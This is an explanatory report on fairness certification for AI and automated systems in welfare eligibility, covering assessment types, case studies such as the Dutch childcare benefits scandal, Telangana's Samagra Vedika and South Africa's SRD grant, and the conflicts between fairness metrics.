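# Fairness certification of AI in public services and welfare eligibility, and whether the law should require it

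## What fairness certification means for benefit systems

Fairness certification is an assessor's formal statement that a software system meets set fairness criteria, made after testing the system against a published standard. In welfare administration, the assessor tests a benefit system, meaning any software that helps a public body find, grant, refuse, reduce, reclaim or investigate benefits. *AI and the future of social protection in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025) cites a European observatory that, as of May 2025, had found 58 uses of AI in social protection by national governments in the EU and 57 by regional and local governments. Public confidence is low, with 40 per cent of respondents to an OECD survey across 27 countries thinking that government use of AI to process and approve applications was good for the people who use social programmes.

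### What benefit systems do

Some benefit systems find people who may need or be entitled to help but have not asked for it. Madrid's city council uses an automated assistant to phone residents over 75 and ask them set questions about loneliness. Caseworkers have since contacted more than 600 of these residents.

Other systems decide claims by applying fixed rules. A 2015 law in Catalonia obliges energy companies to keep supplying households that cannot pay and that meet conditions such as low income. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* (2025) describes how municipalities now check those conditions. The companies send a monthly list of customers in arrears, and civil servants upload it to software that collects each household's data from public databases, applies the conditions and fills in a report. By one estimate, more than half of eligible households missed out on this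 protection before the process was automated.

Fraud and error units use software to choose whom to investigate. The software gives each person or organisation a risk score, which estimates how likely an outcome such as an incorrect claim is, and investigators start with the highest scores. Korea's National Health Insurance Service ranks clinics and hospitals this way, and the United Kingdom uses AI to look for fraud in benefit claims.

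Software also sorts jobseekers and families for support. Employment services use profiling tools that estimate from education and work history who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time, so that counsellors can offer them training early. In the Netherlands, researchers piloted a tool that combined children's height and weight with health practitioners' notes to flag possible abuse.

### Written rules, learned patterns and language models

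How an assessor can examine a system depends largely on how it works. The Catalan software follows written rules, and the same inputs always give the same result. A machine-learning system instead derives patterns from past cases and usually returns a probability.

*Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services* (Quiniou, 2020) explains how certifying a learned model differs from certifying a set of written rules. The study concerned courts and was written for the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organisation. An assessor can read written rules from end to end, and a discriminatory criterion is easy to spot and change. A learned model has no such list of rules, so the assessor has to examine the training data, the learning method and the results. If the model keeps learning in use, the assessor also has to repeat the assessment.

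A rule that anyone can read may still be unfair. The international technical report *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* includes rule-based design in its list of biases. Rules also matter because they are so widely used. The OECD's *Modernising access to social protection* (2024) found that other kinds of automated decision-making were still more common than AI in social protection. The boundary between AI and these other systems is also unsettled. The OECD counts the Catalan software as AI although it only applies written conditions, and a law with a narrower definition would leave it out.

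An agency can use language models, which are models trained to process and produce text, to read claims or to explain a decision to the person it affects. Canada's employment department uses language-processing software to review free-text comments on employment records, and the US health department listed summarising documents and drafting text among its uses of AI in 2024. Software that only reads documents can still serve some people worse than others. Finland's social insurance institution, Kela, put more than 16 million attachments through an AI platform in 2024. The platform does not decide eligibility, but its language tools have almost no training data in the Sámi languages of northern Finland, which makes them less accurate, and staff have to check the output.

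### Certification and other forms of assessment

The terms come from product testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, classifies assessors by their relation to what they assess. A first party provides the product or is itself the object of the assessment. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser or a consumer organisation does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. The vocabulary defines certification as a third party's statement that a product meets stated requirements, and calls the same statement from a first party a declaration.

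A welfare agency that tests a risk-scoring system it built is a first party, even if it hires a consultant who works under its control. An agency that tests software it has bought is a second party. ISO/IEC has no special term for a statement by a second party.

Writers outside the standards bodies use "certification" more loosely. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, list "self-certification" as one kind of certification, while ISO/IEC would call it a declaration. Definitions also differ on whether a third party can be paid by the body it assesses. *Fairness Certification for Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (2024) adopts a definition under which third-party auditors have no contract with the body they audit. ISO/IEC requires freedom from the provider's control, so a certifier paid by the applicant can still count as a third party.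 Many certification schemes, including the EU's environmental label, charge the applicant.

| Form | Who does it | Against what | What the result commits anyone to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification | A third party | A published standard with set criteria | The certifier vouches for the result and can suspend or withdraw its statement |
| Audit | Any party | Requirements that the auditor or client fixes beforehand | Nothing beyond the findings, unless a law or contract adds a duty |
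| Impact assessment | Usually the body that uses the system | Questions about whom the system may harm, sometimes set by law | The body puts the risks and its planned safeguards on record |
| Conformity assessment in EU product law | The provider or an outside body, depending on the product | Legal requirements, which technical standards spell out | The provider shows that the product meets the law before it enters the market |
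| Self-declaration | The provider | A law or standard that the provider names | The provider alone answers for the claim |

Two of these forms have familiar models in European law. The EU's data protection regulation requires an impact assessment before any processing of personal data likely to put people's rights at high risk. The CE mark on toys and appliances is a self-declaration by the manufacturer, who takes sole responsibility for the claim that the product complies with EU rules.

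"Audit" is the least informative term in the table. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2023), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, argue that without shared standards, claims that an AI system has been audited are hard to verify, whoever did the audit, and may even make harm worse. A certificate at least names the standard, but it carries less legal weight than its form suggests. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity does not in itself give any contractual or legal guarantee. Only a statute or a contract can attach legal consequences to it.

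### Discrimination and the four outcomes of a prediction

Fairness criteria borrow from discrimination law, which distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as ethnicity, sex, disability, religion or caste on which the law forbids discrimination. An agency that sent every foreign-born claimant's file to the fraud team would discriminate directly. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everybody when it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the body has no adequate justification for it. For example, requiring all claimants to apply online can exclude many people whose disability prevents them from using a website. Software can discriminate indirectly even if it doesn't record the protected characteristic because, as Quiniou points out, a surname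 can reveal a person's origin and a home address their social position.

An assessor looks for such effects in a system that makes yes-or-no predictions by sorting its outputs into four groups. Suppose an agency runs 1,000 claims, 100 of them incorrect, through a system that flags claims likely to be incorrect.

| | Claim is incorrect | Claim is correct |
|---|---|---|
| System flags the claim | True positive: 80 | False positive: 70 |
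| System does not flag it | False negative: 20 | True negative: 830 |

"Positive" means only that the system predicted what it is designed to detect. The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the system flags, here 70 of 900, or about 8 per cent. Even at that rate, 70 of the 150 claimants whom investigators would visit, nearly half, have done nothing wrong. Most statistical fairness tests calculate shares like these for each group and compare them. If the false positive rate were 6 per cent for one ethnic group and 14 per cent for another, honest claimants in the second group would be more than twice as likely to face a needless investigation.

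How much a false positive matters depends on its consequences. For the Madrid telephone service, the consequence is an unnecessary call. The OECD observes that people will tolerate more false positives when a flag only sets the order in which staff answer calls than when it leads to severe action. It also notes that flagging a family as high-risk can damage the family's relations with the state.

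### How the idea of certification developed

Quiniou's study of December 2020 is an early attempt to work out what certifying AI on ethical grounds would involve. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice had adopted an ethical charter for AI in courts two years earlier and wanted to know whether an assessor could check systems against the charter's principles. The study compared self-assessment, assessment by the commission, assessment by approved outside bodies and continuous monitoring by software. It found self-assessment alone too weak for such a sensitive field, especially if certification were mandatory, and suggested combining methods.

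To address discrimination, Quiniou proposed removing data that could reveal sensitive traits, including home address, income and family situation. The assessor would then change one such detail at a time and check whether the output changed. A benefits agency could run that test, but it could hardly remove the data, because entitlement so often depends on income and family situation.

Tommasi, Bucci and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Fairness Certification in Artificial Intelligence*, treated certification as a measurement problem. They worked at the Politecnico di Torino and Italy's national metrology institute, and wrote soon after the European Commission proposed its AI law. They argued that leaving protected characteristics out of the data does not work, because a learning system finds other variables that carry the same information. Certification lacked numerical measures, and the proposed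 law called for good data governance without saying how to measure it.

Tommasi and colleagues therefore listed what a standard would have to specify: statistical tests for the training data, a ranking of fairness measures (since a system can rarely satisfy all of them at once), a limit on how much accuracy to give up for fairness, and checks that continue after launch. For each measure, the standard would also set the largest gap allowed between groups. If the permitted gap in approval rates were 5 percentage points, a system that approved 80 per cent of men and 74 per cent of women would fail. They did not propose any such figures.

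*Fairness Score and Process Standardization* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal, 2022) sets out a step-by-step procedure for certifying that an AI system is fair. Its lead author worked at India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body. The paper argues for a neutral certifier because many organisations deploy AI that they lack the skill to test, and they have only the developer's word that it is fair. Its Fairness Score condenses several measures and all the protected characteristics into one number. A perfect system scores 1, and a score of 0.9 or above counts as fair.

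The paper's own experiments give a reason to be cautious about relying on a single score. On a German dataset of borrowers, the score rose from 0.896 to 0.914 after the researchers balanced the data by sex, which was enough to pass. But the gap between men's and women's false positive rates, meaning the share of bad credit risks that the model rated as good, widened from 13 to 17 percentage points. Under the procedure, the assessor also checks each measure separately, against a suggested tolerance of 10 per cent either way, and that check would have caught the problem that the score alone missed.

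In July 2023 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre issued TEC 57050:2023, a voluntary standard that uses the Fairness Score to assess and rate the fairness of AI systems. It covers systems that learn from labelled tables of data, so it does not apply to language models. *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard* (2025) presents the standard partly as a response to the risk of unequal service in future telecom networks, a very different setting from welfare eligibility.

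IEEE (2025), the international engineers' association, also published a standard on algorithmic bias in January 2025, which was still a draft when Quiniou wrote. Another IEEE standard, 3198-2025, sets out test cases for measuring the fairness of machine learning. Certification has developed more slowly than standards, and Agarwal and Nene found few third-party schemes anywhere in 2025 and only early discussions about building one in India.

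### The question of a legal duty

*A Seven-Layer Model for Standardising AI Fairness Assessment* (2022) predicted that certification in public services "would soon be a legal requirement". It also described a milder option, in which governments require a fairness certificate from bidders for public contracts. The EU AI Act requires conformity assessment for high-risk systems but, as *It's complicated* (2025) explains, lets some providers assess themselves.

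Quiniou wrote that the companies with the most advanced algorithms may stay out of a voluntary scheme if certification means disclosing their source code. A compulsory scheme can require access to the code, Quiniou added, but a certificate that is hard to obtain can also keep new suppliers out of the market. Whether the law should forbid public bodies to use a benefit system without a fairness certificate also depends on what the tests can detect, who carries them out and what happens to claimants when a system fails.

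## How discrimination enters benefit decisions

Unequal treatment can arise at six points in the handling of a benefit claim, and what a fairness test can detect depends on where it arises. Before the claim arrives, the agency chooses what the software should predict and which past records it should learn from. When the claim comes in, the software reads details about the claimant, searches other databases for the claimant and compares the result with a cut-off. If the agency refuses the claim, the claimant has to show that the refusal is wrong. A system that only applies written rules skips the first two points but can still go wrong at the other four.

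### The choice of what to predict

Agencies rarely have data on exactly what they want to know, so developers use something similar that is already on record. For example, health systems in the United States used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for additional care. It predicted each patient's future costs because cost data were easy to get. As Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) recount in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, researchers who examined the algorithm in 2019 found that the health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Selecting patients by need would have raised the Black share of those chosen from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

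Ragnedda and Ruiu describe the model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". An assessor who compared predicted with actual costs for each group could have found nothing wrong, because the problem appears only when someone compares the scores with a measure of illness.

Fraud units have a similar problem. They want to predict fraud, but their files show which claims investigators examined and judged incorrect. An honest mistake on a form may get the same label as a deliberate lie, and unchecked claims have no label.

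### The records a system learns from

Past records also reflect where officials chose to look. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claims, of which 5 per cent are incorrect. Investigators check 2,000 claims in the first district and find 100 incorrect ones, then check 500 in the second and find 25. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct will rate claims from the first district as four times as risky.

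Accurate records can carry discrimination too. Human Rights Watch's *How the EU's Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* describes an algorithm that Austria's public employment service used to predict jobseekers' prospects from their gender, age, citizenship, health, occupation and work experience. The service gave priority to people with middling prospects. It sent those with poor prospects to a separate agency that deals with problems such as addiction and debt, because it thought ordinary job support would hardly improve their chances.

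Academics and civil society groups found that the algorithm gave lower scores to women over 30, women with childcare duties, migrants and people with disabilities. These scores may well have been accurate forecasts. If employers avoid hiring mothers, mothers stay unemployed for longer, and the records show it. But an agency that withholds training from mothers because of that forecast adds to their disadvantage.

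### Nationality and its proxies

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration treated nationality as a risk factor. It pays childcare benefit in advance and checks entitlement later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to give applications a risk score, and staff examined the highest-scoring ones by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, although foreign nationals living lawfully in the country can also claim.

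In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority reported that the tax administration had used nationality both in the risk model and in its searches for organised fraud. The administration had also kept records it no longer needed of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, which still covered about 1.4 million people in 2018. The authority judged all this unlawful and discriminatory, and in December 2021 it fined the administration €2.75 million.

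Families with high scores lost money only when officials later reclaimed a whole year's benefit over small faults, such as a missing signature. Many parents suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

Nearly 70,000 parents had applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, but in 2025 many were still waiting for a decision on further losses. These totals include parents whom the model never flagged and who were harmed only by the harsh recovery rules, so they do not measure the effect of nationality.

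Deleting nationality from the model would have ended the most obvious discrimination, but proxies could have carried much of the same information. The Austrian algorithm, for example, used the employment rate where a jobseeker lived. Human Rights Watch points out that a low rate may result from discrimination against the ethnic minorities who live there. The Dutch government used SyRI, a fraud-scoring system, mainly in low-income neighbourhoods, so address also affected who was scored. It dropped the system in 2020 after losing in court.

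### Matching databases in Telangana

Many benefit rules depend on facts that another department holds, such as whether a household owns a car. To check them, software has to find the same person in several databases, and any error there can make the claimant lose the benefit. The Reporters' Collective found that thousands of people in the Indian state of Haryana lost their pensions because a family database wrongly listed them as dead.

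Telangana, a southern Indian state of more than 30 million people, uses software called Samagra Vedika to match records. The company Posidex built it in 2016 for the police in Hyderabad, the state capital, and that year the state began using it for food cards, which entitle poor families to cheap rice. Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera, reports that the system draws on as many as 30 government databases. A family cannot have a food card if it owns a four-wheeled vehicle or a business, or if a member has a regular job. The software searches other departments' records for signs of these and tags the family as ineligible if it finds any.

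Different offices record the same name or address in different ways, so the software cannot just look for identical entries. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual solution, entity resolution. The software first cleans the records and groups those that might belong together, to avoid comparing every record with every other. Within each group, it compares pairs of records and calculates how likely they are to describe the same person. It then combines the records it classifies as matches into a single profile. Samagra Vedika appears to compare names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names.

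Bismillah Bee, who peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad, could not renew her family's food card because of a false match. Samagra Vedika linked her husband, Syed Ali, who pulled a rickshaw, to the record of a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, and in 2021 the authorities rejected the family for owning a car.

The number of families who lost food this way is uncertain. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. But that period starts two years before the software came into use, and some of the households were certainly ineligible.

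In April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to verify in the field all 1.9 million cards cancelled since 2016. The judges said the state should have been more cautious before cancelling them, The News Minute reported. By July 2022, 491,899 families had applied for verification. The state had processed 205,734 of these applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent of those processed. The government had earlier said that the software assigned a vehicle or house to the wrong person less than 5 per cent of the time. The two figures measure different things, since the court-ordered checks covered only people who came forward, and a card could have been wrongly cancelled for reasons other than a false match.

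In November 2023, the state's High Court ruled that Maher Bee, whose family had also missed out on benefits because of a car it did not own, was eligible for a ration card whenever the state issued new ones. Two months later, the state was inviting applications and processing them with the same technology, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

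### Automated vetting in South Africa

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to working-age adults who have almost no income. About 8 million people receive it. Since April 2022 the rules have required people to apply online, and the social security agency has automatically checked applicants against two kinds of record.

The agency checks each applicant against government databases, including those of the tax service, the unemployment insurance fund and the student aid scheme. It also checks the applicant's bank account, and refuses the grant if more than R624 came in during the month. If the bank's information conflicts with the databases, the agency uses the bank's.

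Both checks produce errors. People remain in a government database after losing the job or finishing the studies that put them there. In court, opponents of the system cited a 2021 analysis which found that the unemployment data were one to two years old. The analysis suggested that the checks wrongly rejected about 35 per cent of eligible people, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. The bank check counts every deposit as income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received on another person's behalf.

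Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the rules in the High Court in Pretoria and largely won. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Twala (2025) held that the database checks were unreasonable and unfair because the government knew they were inaccurate and kept using them. The judge found that the automated bank check violated the constitutional rights to equality and social security. The court declared the regulations behind both checks invalid and ruled that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments.

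Twala also concluded that the government persisted with the checks to reduce the number of recipients. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had incomes below the threshold but had budgeted for only 10.5 million.

The Treasury defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for a grant of this size. It argued that without the check, the state would pay people who did not need the money. It estimated that leaving gifts and loans out of the calculation would cost up to R60 billion a year. The Department of Social Development's *Social Development on Covid-19 Social Relief of Distress grant judgement* announced an appeal.

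The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reported in *South Africa* that the Treasury warned that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, and that the judges asked whether an online system unfairly excludes people who have no phone. The court had still not ruled by 25 November, and the government was delaying its plans for a permanent basic income until it did (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

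### The cut-off score

An agency turns a score into a decision by setting a cut-off. Amnesty International describes the two extremes for a matching system such as Samagra Vedika, where a match can mark a claim as a duplicate or a fraud. With the cut-off at zero, the software treats every pair of records as a match, so it catches every bad claim but also wrongly flags every honest one. With an infinitely high cut-off, it finds no matches and flags no claims. Between these extremes, reducing the number of honest claims flagged risks missing more bad ones, and vice versa.

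Developers often choose the cut-off by pricing each kind of error and minimising the total cost. Suppose an agency prices a wrong payment at €1,000 and a wrongful refusal at €100, the cost of handling a complaint. If *p* is the probability that a claimant is not entitled, paying the claim costs 1,000 × *p* on average and refusing it costs 100 × (1 − *p*). Refusal is cheaper whenever *p* is above 100/1,100, or about 9 per cent, so the agency would turn away people who are 90 per cent likely to be entitled. If it also counted what the family loses and priced a wrongful refusal at €1,000, it would refuse only claimants who are more likely than not to be ineligible.

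A cut-off that is the same for everyone can still affect groups very differently. In 2014 Poland's labour ministry began using software to sort jobseekers into three categories. People in the lowest category, "distant from the labour market", lost access to help such as apprenticeships, training courses and childcare payments. Human Rights Watch reports that women, older people, people with disabilities and people with little schooling were disproportionately likely to be placed in this category. The country's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2019 because parliament had not approved this use of jobseekers' data, not on grounds of discrimination. The government discontinued the system that December.

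### The burden of proof

A wrongful refusal does less harm if the claimant can get it corrected quickly. In Telangana, the procedure favoured the Samagra Vedika software, because officials had to supply reasons and evidence to disagree with it but could accept its output without any.

Bismillah Bee had to prove that her family did not own a car. With help from a local charity, she found the car's registration number and its real owner. Officials admitted the error but then refused her again, saying her family's income was too high. The Al Jazeera investigation found that this was untrue. By January 2024 she had gone without subsidised food for more than seven years.

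South African applicants could appeal, but only on the evidence the agency already had when they applied. If an outdated database listed someone as employed, they could not submit a dismissal letter to correct it. The government conceded in court that this procedure was too narrow, and the High Court struck out the restriction. Campaigners say that 99 per cent of appeals fail, Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*.

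Claimants in Arkansas could not find out what they had to disprove. The state used an algorithm to allot hours of home care to people on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and many of them lost hours. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) recounts that when one of them complained, nobody in the state could explain the cut. The state abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a state court invalidated it.

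When claimants have to prove that a decision was wrong, one group can lose benefits more often than another even if the software makes errors at the same rate for both. Contesting a decision takes time, confidence with official language and often help from a lawyer or charity. If software wrongly refuses 10 per cent of each group, and half of those refused in the first group but only a tenth in the second get the decision reversed, 5 per cent of the first group and 9 per cent of the second go without their benefit.

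### Unequal error and error that falls on everyone

Some of the systems described above may have made many mistakes about everybody, not just about one group. At the South African appeal, the campaigners put the error rate of the database checks at 33 per cent. If those errors fell evenly on men and women, a test comparing the sexes would find no gap, even though the system wrongly excluded a third of the people it should have accepted.

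Ordinary software faults can have this effect. In January 2021 the French family benefits agency updated its system to apply a new formula for housing benefit. The agency estimated that the changes caused delays or errors for 1 to 2 per cent of about six million recipients, or 60,000 to 120,000 people. One woman learned that she supposedly owed €1,400. Her caseworker could see that this was a software error but could not correct it.

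Some errors fall between the two kinds. The United Kingdom's Universal Credit adjusts each month's benefit to the wages the claimant received that month. A claimant paid twice in one month appears to have earned double and receives much less benefit. Australia's Robodebt scheme also mishandled the timing of earnings, by averaging annual income to calculate debts. The British rule is the same for all claimants, but it harms people in irregular or low-paid work most. If one sex or ethnic group does more of that work, the rule may amount to indirect discrimination.

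The equality finding in the South African case was based on comparing types of claimant. Recipients of other grants can apply in person and face no automated bank check, and Twala saw no good reason to treat applicants for this grant worse. The judgment did not compare error rates between ethnic groups or between men and women.

Nobody has established whether the errors in Telangana were unequal. Researchers at Amnesty International suspected that Samagra Vedika excluded some groups more than others. Matching by name could well have that effect, because false matches are more likely in a community where many people share a few names. The researchers planned to run invented records through EntityMatch, the general-purpose Posidex product on which the state's system is based, to see which ones it matched. They gave up after a year because access to the software cost too much. The state had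 meanwhile refused to give journalists the source code, saying that the company had rights over it.

### What a test of the software could reveal

Comparing the software's outputs between groups can reveal some of these problems directly, while others need information from outside the software.

| Entry point | Documented case | Could a test of the software reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of target | US health-cost algorithm | Only if the assessor has a separate measure of need |
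| Past records | Austrian jobseeker algorithm | It would show lower scores for some groups, but not whether discrimination by employers caused them |
| Protected characteristics and proxies | Dutch childcare benefits | Yes for nationality, which appears in the list of inputs; proxies require data on each person's group |
| Database matching | Samagra Vedika, South African grant | Only if someone checks a sample of real matches against the facts |
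| Cut-off | Polish jobseeker categories | Yes, if the assessor uses the same cut-off as the agency and knows each person's group |
| Burden of proof | Arkansas home care, South African appeals | No; the evidence is in case files and appeal results |

Matching errors are especially easy to miss because an assessor often starts from a finished table with one row per claimant. The table would already wrongly list Bismillah Bee's family as owning a car. Software that refused the family a food card would be applying the rule correctly to that entry, so the test would count the refusal as correct.

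## How fairness is measured and why the measures conflict

Whether a benefit system passes a fairness test can depend on the measure the assessor chooses. Suppose a fraud-detection system checks 10,000 claims from each of two ethnic groups, A and B, and the assessor knows which claims are incorrect. The base rate, here the share of incorrect claims, is 10 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B.

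| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims, flagged | 600 | 1,200 |
| Incorrect claims, not flagged | 400 | 800 |
| Correct claims, flagged | 600 | 1,200 |
| Correct claims, not flagged | 8,400 | 6,800 |

### The main measures

Researchers and practitioners mostly use six measures of fairness. In the formulas below, "P(flag given A)" is the probability that the system flags a claim from group A.

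| Measure | Formula | Plain reading | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | P(flag given A) − P(flag given B), ideally 0 | The system flags the same share of each group | 12% − 24% = −12 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | Lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate, ideally 1 | The same comparison as a ratio | 0.50 for flags, 0.86 for no flag |
| Equal opportunity | P(flag given incorrect, A) = P(flag given incorrect, B) | The system catches the same share of true cases in each group | 60% and 60% |
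| Equalized odds | Equal opportunity, plus P(flag given correct, A) = P(flag given correct, B) | False positive rates match as well | 6.7% and 15% of correct claims flagged |
| Predictive parity | P(incorrect given flag, A) = P(incorrect given flag, B) | A flag is right equally often in each group | 50% and 50% |
| Calibration | P(incorrect given score s, A) = P(incorrect given score s, B), for every s | The same score means the same risk | Requires scores as well as flags |

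The system is fair by equal opportunity and predictive parity and unfair by statistical parity and equalized odds.

Statistical parity doesn't measure whether the flags are right. Even a perfect system would fail this test, because it would flag 1,000 claims in group A and 2,000 in group B. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) gives this as the motive for equalized odds, which a perfect system always satisfies. Equalized odds and its looser version, equal opportunity, come from Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). According to Know-Center, an Austrian AI research centre, statistical parity suits someone who thinks the groups are really alike, whatever the records suggest, while equalized odds suits someone who trusts the records.

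Software toolkits often report an average odds difference, which is the mean of the gap in false positive rates and the gap in true positive rates (the share of true cases caught). Here the gaps are 8.3 points and zero, so the average is only 4.2 points. Two large gaps of equal size in opposite directions would average to zero.

A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose the system flags everyone who scores 0.4 or 0.8, and these scores are accurate for both groups. If 75 of every 100 flagged people in group A score 0.4 and the other 25 score 0.8, 50 of the 100 flags are correct. If the proportions are reversed in group B, 70 of every 100 are correct.

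All these measures compare groups. *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts them with individual fairness, under which two people who differ only in a protected characteristic get the same decision. Quiniou's proposed test checks for this by changing one personal detail at a time. A system could pass that test and still flag one ethnic group far more often because it relies on postcodes.

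### The four-fifths rule

The disparate impact ratio has the best-known threshold in the field. Under the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on hiring tests (EEOC, 1978), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 50 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the threshold of 0.8.

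The agency wrote the rule for jobs, where people want to be selected. In a fraud system people want to be left alone, and the result depends on whether the assessor counts the people left alone or the people flagged. The system in the example leaves alone 88 per cent of group A and 76 per cent of group B, a ratio of 0.86, which passes. But group B is twice as likely to be flagged for investigation, so the ratio of the flag rates is 0.50. When few people are flagged, counting those left alone can hide almost any disparity. A system that flagged 1 per cent of one group and 5 per cent of another would still score 0.96 by that method.

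### When a flag brings an investigation and when it brings help

When a fraud unit flags claims wrongly, it harms honest claimants. If false positive rates are equal, honest claimants in both groups are equally likely to be flagged. Equal opportunity requires only that incorrect claims be equally likely to be caught in both groups, so honest claimants in one group could still be flagged more often than those in the other.

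Predictive parity makes a flag equally good grounds for suspicion in both groups, and calibration makes a given score indicate the same risk in both. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points out that a decision-maker who knows that the same score means different risks in different groups has an incentive to treat their members differently. Statistical parity equalises the rate of investigation across groups, which protects a group from extra scrutiny even if its recorded error rate is higher.

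The priorities change when a flag brings a training place or a call from a social worker. Equal opportunity becomes the main protection, because the people harmed are those who need help and are not flagged. A gap in false positive rates means that one group gets more unneeded offers, which matters mostly when places are scarce. Predictive parity means that the same share of each group's places goes to people who need them. Statistical parity can work against the needier group. If 1,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B needed training, equal numbers of places would give group B half as many per person in need.

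Many agencies help or investigate only the people with the highest scores. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) notes that groups whose outcomes are harder to predict tend to get less extreme scores. Such a group is likely to get too few places when an agency helps only the top scorers.

A standard also has to define "positive". The formulas above treat a flag as the positive result. If a standard instead treated the favourable result as positive, equal opportunity would become a different test in a fraud system. It would compare the shares of honest claimants who are not flagged, which is equivalent to comparing false positive rates when a flag is the positive result.

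### Why the measures conflict

For a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, three steps link the false positive rate (FPR) to the true positive rate (TPR) and the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are right.

1. The group has *p* × *N* true cases, and the system catches TPR × *p* × *N* of them.
2. For every right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If 80 per cent of flags are right, for instance, there is one wrong flag for every four right ones. Multiplying this ratio by the number of true cases caught gives the number of wrong flags.
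3. Those wrong flags fall on the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who are not true cases. Dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this equation to analyse scores that predict reoffending. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system flags nobody wrongly or flags nobody correctly.

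In the example, PPV is 0.5 and TPR is 0.6 in both groups. The formula gives a false positive rate of 0.111 × 1 × 0.6 = 6.7 per cent for group A (600 of 9,000 honest claimants) and 0.25 × 1 × 0.6 = 15 per cent for group B (1,200 of 8,000). The rate is higher for group B even though nobody designed the system to be harder on its members. Group B has more incorrect claims to catch, every correct flag comes with a wrong one, and the wrong flags fall on fewer honest people.

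An agency that wants equal false positive rates has to give up one of the other equalities.

| | Honest claimants flagged | Incorrect claims caught | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A now | 600 (6.7%) | 600 (60%) | 50% |
| Group B now | 1,200 (15%) | 1,200 (60%) | 50% |
| Group B at 6.7%, keeping PPV | 533 (6.7%) | 533 (27%) | 50% |
| Group B at 6.7%, keeping TPR | 533 (6.7%) | 1,200 (60%) | 69% |
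| Group A at 15%, keeping TPR | 1,350 (15%) | 600 (60%) | 31% |

If half the flags must still be correct, the system can catch only 27 per cent of group B's incorrect claims, and it misses 667 more of them. Catching 60 per cent with fewer wrong flags would require a better model or better data for group B, which may not exist. The agency could also equalise the rates by making the system worse for group A, but this would mean investigating 750 more honest people without helping anyone in group B.

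A more practical option is a higher cut-off for group B, which would reduce both its wrong flags and its right ones. Chouldechova thinks letting PPV differ may be the best compromise in some cases, and notes that separate cut-offs can do this. But the agency would then treat people differently because of their ethnicity. Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2023), in *Recommendations for Bias Mitigation Methods*, warn that UK equality law forbids changing outcomes based on a protected characteristic except in special cases.

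The conflict became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups (predictive parity). Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from ProPublica's Florida data and found that both sides' figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so a score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates. Equalising the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity would have meant missing about 70 per cent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

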